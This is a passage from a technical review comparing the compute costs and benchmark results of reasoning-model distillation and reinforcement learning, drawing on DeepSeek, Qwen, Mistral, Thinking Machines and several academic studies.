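| Trace distillation, then RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Trace distillation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than RL on every test with a tenth of the compute. RL used about 1,400 GPU-hours for each point it added on the 2024 AIME, and on-policy distillation used about 93.

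The Qwen team also measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries. On the 2024 AIME, RL left this share at 90.0%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. The team takes this as a sign that distillation helps the student explore more widely. But the gain was only one problem on each of the 2024 and 2025 tests, and Ge and colleagues saw a similar measure fall for some students. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence for a general effect.

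The table gives no compute figures for the initial trace distillation or for the teacher, which was one of two larger Qwen3 models. The report gives the result of RL on the largest, with 235 billion parameters, whose 2024 AIME score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in only 170 steps, but not the compute those steps used. The student's RL run also started from the distilled model, so it depended on a teacher too. An RL run from the untouched base model might have used more compute or reached a lower score.

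The comparison also depends on when each run stopped. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, tracked both methods while training students of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. On-policy distillation brought quick gains, then levelled off and sometimes got worse, particularly when teacher and student came from different model families. RL was slower but kept improving for longer. On this evidence, a large RL budget might narrow the gap that the Qwen team found, and getting a student past the level where distillation stalls will still take some RL. Wang and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which uses the teacher's preferences to weight the RL updates and beat plain on-policy distillation by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average.

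### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines repeated the Qwen experiment with public models and reported compute savings of 9 to 30 times. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, first trained on 400,000 traces and reached 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The distillation used about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, split almost evenly between the student's computation and the teacher's scoring.

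The alternative in this comparison is to keep fine-tuning on traces. The student's score had been rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, so Thinking Machines extended the line and estimated that it would reach 70% at about 2 million. Nobody ran that training. The size of the saving then depends on what counts as a cost:

- If the traces already exist, or many training runs share them, the extra fine-tuning needs $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and on-policy distillation is 9 times cheaper.
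- Scoring text runs efficiently in parallel, so in GPU-hours the same comparison gives about 18 times.
- If the teacher has to write the traces for this one student, the cost of fine-tuning rises to $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and the saving is about 30 times.

The comparison with RL rests on an assumption. Thinking Machines judged that the Qwen team's 17,920 GPU-hours of RL used about as much compute as fine-tuning on 2 million prompts. At the speed assumed above for R1's students, the extra fine-tuning would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, or 3,600 at a third of that speed. If these estimates are closer to the truth, the saving over RL is larger than the saving over fine-tuning.

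These ratios cover only the training that produced the last ten points on the AIME. Generating and training on the first 400,000 traces took $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, seven times as many as the on-policy stage that followed. The published figures for the 2-million-prompt route appear to count only the additional 1.6 million prompts, because they are exactly four times the figures for 400,000. If both routes start from the base model, the saving falls to 3.4 times excluding the compute the teacher used to generate traces and 4.4 times including it, well below 30.

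Thinking Machines did measure RL directly in a smaller test. It trained the base model by RL on mathematics questions, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 steps, whereas RL had taken about 70. Each distillation step also used less compute because the texts were shorter and the batches smaller, so distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. This is a cleaner test than the main one because the teacher and student were the same size and reached the same score. It is also the easiest possible case, since the student only had to learn a modest change to its own weights.

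### Distillation in 30 GPU-hours

On-policy distillation normally needs the teacher running on its own chips for as long as the student trains. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, removed that requirement:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's traces.
2. Have the student write one answer to each training question, and cut each answer off at 4,096 tokens.
3. Have the teacher score every token of those answers once, and store the scores.
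4. Train the student for 150 steps on the stored scores, recalculating only its own probabilities.

With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, steps 2 to 4 took 10, 4 and 16 GPU-hours, 30 in total. Ordinary on-policy distillation took 120 GPU-hours, and its student scored 68.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 69.9% for the shortcut. The shortcut should fail if the student changes a lot during training, because the stored answers would no longer resemble what it writes. In practice, the student changed very little. In a run with a smaller student, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one averaged 0.94.

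The 30 GPU-hours exclude step 1 and the teacher's generation of the traces. Wu and colleagues list 3,000 fine-tuning steps of 128 sequences, each up to 16,384 tokens long, or at most 6.3 billion tokens. The formula used for R1's students gives about 240 GPU-hours for that many tokens. The real figure may be higher, because the same formula gives only 6 GPU-hours for step 4, which took 16. The fine-tuned student already scored 63.7% before step 2, so the published 30 GPU-hours cover only the last six points. By this estimate, step 1 and the traces took at least eight times as much compute.

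The method also limits how far a developer can reuse traces. When the fine-tuning traces came from one teacher and the scores from another, ordinary on-policy distillation lost 3.7 points. The version with stored scores lost 6.8, its entire gain over the fine-tuned student. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using the same teacher for both. They note that the Thinking Machines experiment used two different teachers, so it might have done better with one. A developer who switches to a new teacher has to generate the traces again, which they describe as a one-time cost to spread over several experiments. In the cost formula, each new teacher therefore adds its own $C_{traces}$ as well as its own $C_{teacher}$.

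On-policy distillation for an 8-billion-parameter student takes from 30 GPU-hours to the Qwen team's 1,800. The Qwen run gained 19 points, compared with 6 for the smaller run, and covered programming as well as mathematics. Even 1,800 GPU-hours is small beside the compute used for RL, so the difference hardly affects how many students must be distilled before the compute saved matches the compute used to train the teacher.

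### How many students repay a teacher

Distillation becomes the cheaper route when the savings on all the students add up to more than the teacher and its traces cost. Setting the two sides of the cost formula equal gives the number of students at which that happens:

$$N^* = \frac{C_{teacher} + C_{traces}}{C_{RL} - c_{student}}$$

With DeepSeek's total for the teacher and its traces, and the Qwen team's figures for the student,

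$$N^* = \frac{147{,}000}{17{,}920 - 1{,}800} \approx 9.1$$

Distilling nine students saves almost as much compute as training the teacher used, and a tenth produces a net saving. Replacing the Qwen team's 1,800 GPU-hours per student with 30 lowers the break-even point only to 8.2 students. The break-even point depends far more on how much of the teacher's compute the students have to offset.

| What the students must repay | GPU-hours | Students needed |
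|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the developer wanted the teacher anyway | 0 | 1 |
| The traces only | 5,000 | 1 |
| The checkpoint that wrote the traces, and the traces | 130,000 | 9 |
| Everything in DeepSeek's table | 147,000 | 10 |
| Double that, as a guess at experiments and failed runs | 294,000 | 19 |

The top two rows describe the usual situation. DeepSeek wanted R1 as a product, so the first small student already saved money. Another company can download R1 and pay nothing for the teacher's training.

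The lower rows are only illustrative, because they combine figures from two companies that measured different things. The Qwen team's student learned from the team's own teachers, not from R1. The team didn't publish how much compute those teachers took to train, but they are smaller than R1 and may have needed less. The hours may also come from different chips running different software, and DeepSeek's total includes training in general helpfulness and safety that the Qwen student didn't need.

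The two routes also ended at different scores, 67.6% for RL and 74.4% for distillation. Reaching 74.4% with RL would have taken more than 17,920 GPU-hours, so distillation would have made up for the teacher's training compute after fewer students. Both routes included trace distillation, whose compute is unreported. Counting it wouldn't change the difference between them, but its omission is another reason to treat the RL figure as too low for a model that starts without a teacher.

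Still, the two RL figures are roughly consistent. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so R1-Zero's run took about 2,700 GPU-hours per billion active parameters. RL on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 2,200. The agreement may be partly luck, since the runs had different lengths and starting points, but it suggests that the break-even point is not badly wrong.

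It also suggests that distilling larger students recovers the teacher's compute sooner, because each one avoids a larger RL run. If a teacher used 100 times as much compute as R1 and each small student still saved 16,120 GPU-hours, it would take more than 900 students to make up for it. To justify that much compute, a developer has to want the teacher for its own sake or distil it into models nearly as large.

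## Experiments that compare distillation with reinforcement learning on the same model

Distillation saves money only if the student is about as good as the one RL would have produced. Several teams have tested this by training the same model both ways. Their results range from distillation scoring 25 points higher to RL scoring 28 points higher, although most of RL's leads were under 5 points. Much of the spread comes from the choice of teacher, the quality of the RL and the kind of problem tested.

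### DeepSeek's test on a 32-billion-parameter model

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the six students in science and programming as well as mathematics. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 |
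| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1,205 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning training, by 20 points on the AIME, a mathematics test, but scored about half as much on LiveCodeBench and 16 points less on GPQA. The 32-billion-parameter student came within 10 points of R1 on all three benchmarks.

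DeepSeek then tried to reach the same level without a teacher by running RL on Qwen2.5-32B with mathematics, programming and science questions. The training lasted over 10,000 steps, about as many as R1-Zero had.

| Benchmark | RL alone | Distilled from R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 |
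| GPQA | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 |

The RL model roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, so the run was respectable for its time. The distilled model still scored higher on every benchmark, with the largest margin on the AIME.

RL did even worse on smaller models. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and did not become more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains from RL only at 32 billion parameters and above.

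RL did work on one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, so its pretraining data could not have included a reasoning model's traces. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. RL can therefore produce reasoning in a small model whose training data contained no such traces. The model's mathematical specialization probably helped, since RL needs some early successes. But R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which started from a later Qwen mathematics model, scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME.

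The 32-billion-parameter test has a serious confound, because the 25.6-point gap reflects both the training method and the teacher. The RL model learned only from its own attempts, whereas the distilled model learned from a 671-billion-parameter teacher that had already been through a very large RL run. A cleaner test would train the 32-billion-parameter model by RL, then distil its traces into a fresh copy of the same base model. In theory, the copy would score near 47%, not 73%.

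The confound hardly matters for a developer that has R1 or can download it, because DeepSeek tested exactly the choice that developer faces, but it matters a lot for a developer with no stronger model to learn from.

### Mistral's near tie

Mistral, a French AI company, tested the same question on a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller gap. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the company first trained a larger model, Magistral Medium, by RL without using traces from any existing reasoning model, raising its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral then trained separate versions of the smaller model on Medium's traces alone, by RL alone, and on the traces followed by RL.

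| Benchmark | Traces only | RL only | Traces, then RL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4% | 65.8% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6% | 51.9% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| GPQA | 63.4% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 52.2% | 46.4% | 55.8% | 59.4% |

Distillation did better than RL in programming and on the 2025 AIME, but worse in science and on MATH-500. The distilled model's score on the 2024 AIME is slightly inflated because Mistral used that test to choose which checkpoint to keep.

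*Scale or Reason?* (2025) averages the benchmark scores for each company's test and concludes from both results that small models need distillation to perform strongly. Distillation beats RL by 71.55 to 58.45 in DeepSeek's test and by 60.71 to 58.91 in Mistral's. But the Mistral average includes majority-vote scores on both AIME tests, and the DeepSeek average doesn't include such scores. Without them, Mistral's gap falls from 1.8 points to 0.4, which doesn't support the conclusion.

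Most of the difference between the companies' results is in the RL runs. Mistral's RL-only model scored 19 points higher on the 2024 AIME than DeepSeek's, although it was smaller. The teachers don't explain the difference, because Magistral Medium scored 73.6% on the same test, almost the same as the 74.0% of the R1 checkpoint that generated DeepSeek's traces.

Mistral's RL run started from a stronger model and used better problems. The 24-billion-parameter model already scored 32.2% on the 2024 AIME before any RL. Mistral cut 699,000 mathematics problems to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard by having a model attempt each problem 16 times. The first model used for this grading was too weak and would probably have discarded many hard but valid problems, so Mistral trained a separate 24-billion-parameter model by RL just to grade all the problems again. That extra run belongs in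 $C_{RL}$, so a strong RL result on a small model can cost more than the final run alone.

Mistral took some of the traces from Medium's own RL run, keeping correct attempts except the short ones from early in the run, and then had Medium answer more questions to produce the rest. A developer that saves its RL attempts can avoid part of $C_{traces}$.

Mistral also trained the 24-billion-parameter model on one subject at a time. RL on mathematics alone raised its LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and RL on programming alone raised it to 42.7%. Mathematics training therefore produced more than three-quarters of the gain from programming training. This suggests that some domains can share one RL run, but it is weak evidence about a domain like office work, because mathematics and programming are similar subjects that both have short problems and checkable answers.

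### The same questions for both methods

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with RL on the same questions, using eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For distillation, the teacher wrote one trace per question and the student trained on each trace once. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by RL, except for the smallest student, whose teacher had 1.5 billion parameters. Scores are averaged over GSM8K (grade-school word problems), Minerva Math and MATH-500.

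| Student | Base model | Distilled | RL | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | Not run |
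| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | Not run |

RL outperformed distillation on seven of the eight models, by 1 to 4.5 points on six of them and by 28 points on the largest Llama model.

The exception shows a weakness of RL, which strengthens whatever already works for the model even when a better approach exists. Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually answers by writing Python code and then making up the output, since it has no way to run the code. This often gives the right answer, so RL rewarded the habit. The teacher's traces contained no such code, so distillation removed the habit.

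Javaheri and colleagues also ran something close to the control that DeepSeek's test lacked. They distilled a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL into a fresh copy of its own base model. This student scored 80.4%, about two points below its teacher's 82.2%. A student of the 14-billion-parameter teacher did no better, at 80.1%. These results fit the theory that a student gets close to its teacher but doesn't pass it.

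Both methods used the same questions, but the experiment didn't match their compute. The student was trained on one trace per question, while RL had the model generate many attempts at each. RL produced the better model in most of these comparisons, but they don't show that it was the better use of a fixed number of GPU-hours.

### Why the results disagree

The number of traces is one difference. DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 filtered examples, with two or three passes over the data. Javaheri and colleagues tried 3 and 8 traces per question and up to five passes on their smallest student, and neither helped. Filtering out wrong traces gained less than a point on the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. However, adding traces for the same questions is different from adding new questions, and DeepSeek's data was far more varied.

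A small model can learn by RL as long as it sometimes solves the problems it trains on, so model size matters less than it seems to. DeepSeek's small models failed at RL on hard problems, but Javaheri and colleagues' even smaller models did well, partly because the weaker ones trained on medium-difficulty questions.

They also compared R1's own 32-billion-parameter student with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which other researchers had trained by RL from the same base model. On tests easier than the AIME, the RL model averaged 93.6% and R1's student 91.4%. The same student had beaten DeepSeek's RL model by 25 points on the AIME. All three models have 32 billion parameters, so size can't explain the different results.

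How the models were tested probably matters most. Javaheri and colleagues cut off answers at 2,048 tokens, while the traces that trained R1's students averaged about 5,400. Under this limit, R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with 94.3% in DeepSeek's own test. When the researchers replaced the teacher of their 7-billion-parameter student with Qwen3-14B, a much stronger reasoner, the student's average fell to 54.4%, below the 70.0% it had before any training. Most likely, the student had learned to reason at length and reached the token limit before finishing.

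Harder benchmarks deserve more weight in comparing training compute, because RL needs the least compute on short problems that a small model can already sometimes solve. On the AIME, distillation from a strong teacher scored far higher than RL in DeepSeek's and the Qwen team's experiments, and about the same in Mistral's, where the RL was unusually careful.

### What a base model can already solve

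Scores for a single attempt can hide what a model is capable of. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. They measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it within 128 attempts.

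One study compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. The RL versions solved more problems when each model got one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL version could. In one of the study's own RL runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

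The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL stays within the limits of the base model, while distillation can bring in reasoning patterns from outside it.

If that is right, RL makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. That reliability is still valuable, because a model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use unless something can identify the correct attempt. Reliability also makes a model a good teacher for distillation. But to advance the frontier, developers would need better base models as well as more RL.

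Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern and offered an explanation. Imagine a perfect teacher $\pi_T$ that gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reverse KL divergence from the student to this teacher is

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta H(\pi_\theta)\big) + \text{constant}$$

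where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the student's answers are. Minimising the left side is the same as maximising the reward plus a bonus for variety. RL with such a bonus therefore amounts to reverse-KL distillation from a perfect teacher, which tolerates a student that concentrates on a few correct answers and abandons the rest. The trace distillation loss corresponds to forward KL, which penalises the student for missing anything the teacher does. The student spreads its bets, so it covers more problems but also makes more mistakes on any one attempt.

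There is good reason to doubt the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. The researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

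Yue and colleagues' RL runs were also small, with 2,000 training problems and 8 attempts per question. Raising this to 32 attempts helped slightly, but the base model still won at high $k$. They left open whether much larger runs would change the result. Wang and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems, and the share of 2025 AIME problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved within 16 tries rose from 43.3% to 65.0%. The same measure rose on five other competitions. These results don't refute Yue and colleagues, because their crossovers often came well after 16 tries and Wang and colleagues' model had already been through post-training. They do show that RL can improve the share of problems solved within many tries, as well as first-attempt accuracy.

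Distillation can extend the range of problems a model is able to solve, but it doesn't do so reliably. R1's student gained a wider range, but its teacher was about a hundred times its size, so the gain may come from R1 rather than from the method. In *RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the traces of a 32-billion-parameter one. Its accuracy on one attempt rose from 18.4% to 29.3%, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 80.4% to 77.7%. Ge and colleagues likewise found a narrower range in three of eight cases with on-policy distillation.

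### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek did not apply RL to its six distilled models, though it expected that RL would improve them substantially. Mistral's results support this expectation, as RL after trace distillation added 5.3 points on the 2024 AIME and 7.2 on the 2025 AIME. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to combine distillation with RL only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. On all five models, the combination beat either method alone. It gained only 0.5 to 1.3 points over RL alone for the Qwen models, but more than 6 for Llama and Gemma.

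Dong and colleagues got the opposite result with trace distillation. They prepared Qwen3-8B for RL in two ways, using Qwen3-32B as the teacher and 100,000 mathematics questions. They then ran the same RL procedure on 17,000 other questions. The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 51.9% | +15.4 |
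| Trace distillation | 37.8% | 47.5% | +9.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0% | 59.2% | +22.2 |

Trace distillation gave the best score before RL but the worst score after it. On-policy distillation barely changed the student before RL but improved its final score by 7.3 points. The differences were much smaller when the researchers repeated the test on models that also handle images. Final averages were 61.7% without distillation, 61.3% after trace distillation and 63.0% after on-policy distillation.

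The student trained on traces may have varied its reasoning too little. Dong and colleagues measured each model's entropy at words such as "however" and "suppose", where reasoning can change direction. It was 0.97 for the base model, 1.05 after on-policy distillation and only 0.24 after trace distillation. Mistral noticed the same loss of variety in its distilled model and compensated by letting RL raise the probability of unlikely tokens faster, which could be why RL still helped there. But this explanation is incomplete, because in groups of eight attempts the trace-distilled student produced a mixture of right and wrong answers about as often as the others (56% of the time, compared with 54%), so RL had just as much feedback to learn from.

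These results are also evidence against the idea that distillation helps RL by making more problems solvable. Before RL, the unprepared model solved 80.4% of problems within 64 attempts and the one prepared by on-policy distillation solved 80.0%, but their final scores differed by 7.3 points.

In the tests on models that handle images, reverse KL gave the better student before RL (60.7% versus 60.2% for forward KL), but forward KL gave the better one after RL (64.9% versus 63.0%). A developer that plans to run RL after distillation therefore can't pick the best recipe from the distilled models' scores alone, and may have to run RL on several students to compare them.

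### The cost of finishing a student with RL

If every student needs its own RL run after distillation, the cost formula gains a term:

$$C_{teacher} + C_{traces} + N \times (c_{student} + c_{finish})$$

In the hypothetical case where a full RL run takes 100 units, ten distilled students take 115 units and ten RL runs take 1,000. If each student also needs a 40-unit finishing run, roughly the ratio of R1's training to R1-Zero's, the distillation total rises to 515. If the finishing run is as long as a full one, the total is 1,115, and distillation makes the students better but saves nothing.

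There is little evidence on which case is typical. Dong and colleagues compared final scores, not compute, and stopped each RL run when it became unstable. The Qwen team used its 17,920 GPU-hours of RL to finish training a student that had already learned from traces. A developer can skip this final RL run if it accepts a student slightly below its teacher, but gaining the last few points requires spending much of $C_{RL}$ again for each model.

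### Can a student pass its teacher?

Mistral's student scored 8.2 points below its teacher on the 2024 AIME before its finishing run and 2.9 points below afterward. The student passed the teacher only on MATH-500, where both were already above 94%.

Wang and colleagues came closest to full parity by building the teacher into RL. Their method works as follows:

1. The student writes 8 attempts at a problem, and each gets an ordinary RL advantage.
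2. The teacher reads the attempts. For each token, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's.
3. It limits extreme ratios and rescales the rest, so that each attempt as a whole keeps its normal weight.
4. In attempts with a positive advantage, tokens that the teacher prefers get more of the credit. Other attempts get the usual RL update.

The restriction in step 4 is essential because, in a failed attempt, extra weight on the tokens the teacher rates most likely would push the student away from them. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter student's average score fell by 8.8 points.

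With this method, the student averaged 58.96% on ten mathematics benchmarks, and its 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 58.98%. The student scored higher than the teacher on five benchmarks, lower on four and the same on one. The same student reached 57.4% with RL alone, 56.0% with on-policy distillation, and 56.4% with the RL and distillation losses added together in one run.

The student's near-perfect match with its teacher is a modest result, because the teacher was only twice the student's size and RL without a teacher came within 1.6 points of the teacher's score. The smaller students in the same experiments scored far below that teacher, at 46.5% with 1.7 billion parameters and 40.0% with 1.5 billion.

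## Experiments on how many traces are needed and what students take from them

DeepSeek trained R1's students on about 800,000 examples. Within weeks, two academic teams had each fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about a thousand examples and gained much of the same improvement in competition mathematics. A thousand examples can't cover every kind of problem on the test, so it is unclear what the student learns from a trace, or whose compute produced the skill.

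### A thousand traces

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose their 1,000 traces in four steps.

1. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace and an answer for each.
2. They threw out failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581, and set aside 384 from sources they trusted.
3. They threw out questions that either of two ordinary Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could already answer. That left 24,496.
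4. They filled the remaining places by picking a field at random and drawing a question from it, favouring those with long traces.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, with five passes over the 1,000 traces. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or 7 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,640 GPU-hours for R1's student of the same size. The same formula gives 3.6 GPU-hours for the s1 run, about half the actual figure, so the estimates for R1's students may also be about half the true figures.

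In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve within a few tries, then those that R1 and other strong models solved too often, which left 817. They collected solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1, and chose the ones that explained the hard steps at length and checked the results. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model, so training should have cost about as little.

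| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, tested by the s1 team | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Untuned, tested by the LIMO team | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| R1's student | About 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The two teams' AIME scores for the same untuned model are ten points apart, a gap of only three problems. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 answers per problem.

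With a technique called budget forcing, the s1 model solved two more problems, which raised its score to 56.7%. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers prevented it from stopping and appended "Wait", so it continued and sometimes caught a mistake.

Choosing which traces to train on seems to have helped, since a thousand drawn at random from the same pool gave only 36.7% on the AIME. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the chosen thousand. The 95% confidence interval for that one-problem difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so it is unclear from this test whether the other 58,000 traces helped.

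Selecting these small sets cut $c_{student}$ from 394 GPU-hours to 7, but it left $C_{traces}$ about the same or raised it. Gemini had to generate all 59,000 traces before the selection, and the LIMO filter needed repeated attempts by R1 and other strong models.

### What more traces add

Other teams fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on larger sets of traces, most of them written by R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists several examples.

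| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |
| s1's questions with R1's traces | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 56.7% or 63.3% |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek's own set | About 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |

On these figures, training on 79,000 traces instead of 1,000 adds about five correct answers out of 30 on the AIME, and training on 1.4 million adds no more. The largest sets also cover programming, science and ordinary chat, which the AIME doesn't test, so their extra examples may still be useful.

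The table is weak evidence, though. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that open reasoning models often differ in several ways at once, including training data, reasoning style and test-time compute. Two teams trained on the same 17,000 public traces and reported scores two problems apart. The gap is larger for R1's student, for which DeepSeek reports 72.6% and a later table by Muennighoff and colleagues gives 58.3% on the same exam. That table also gives it 49.6% on the 2025 AIME, against 50.0% for the model trained on 1,000 R1 traces. If those figures are right, training on 800 times as many examples did not raise the score. Light-R1's 64.3% on the 2025 exam suggests that more traces do help when they are well chosen.

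Smaller students need far more. The *OpenThoughts* team fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on successive datasets, and their AIME 2024 scores went from 14.3% with 17,000 examples to 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The last jump came mostly from a better recipe. The team had run more than 1,000 experiments, each training a student on 31,600 examples and changing one step of the pipeline. Several of the results go against common practice:

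- QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, was a better teacher than R1 despite lower scores on the same benchmarks.
- Filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference.
- Questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mix of 8 or 16.
- Sampling up to 16 answers per question gave large gains, although Javaheri and colleagues saw no benefit from 3 or 8 on a much smaller student.

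The resulting model averaged 55.3% over 12 benchmarks, while R1's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.9%. Two models that other teams made by running RL on the same R1 student averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. Better traces therefore raised scores at least as much as running RL after distillation did, and anyone can reuse the traces to train other students.

Thinking Machines took its 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, the same 1.2-million-example set. Its logarithmic curve holds only after the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts. The step from 60% on the 2024 AIME at 400,000 to a projected 70% at 2 million implies

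$$\text{score}(n) \approx 60 + 4.3\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{n}{400{,}000}\right)$$

or about 4.3 points for each doubling. At 1.2 million the formula gives 67%, close to the 69.0% that the OpenThoughts student reached with a different base model. If the trend continued, 80% would take about 10 million prompts. The first gains are cheap and the later ones cost five times as many traces for every ten points.

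### Taught or drawn out

The small-set results have two possible explanations. The student may learn to reason from the traces, acquiring a skill that the teacher's RL run produced. Or it may have learned the mathematics in pretraining, and learn from the traces only how to use what it knows, by working at length, checking and starting again.

Ye and colleagues argue for the second reading. They hypothesize that the number of examples a model needs depends on how much it already knows, not on how hard the task is. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest the same as an untested guess. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the s1 model, goes further and treats the result as showing that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

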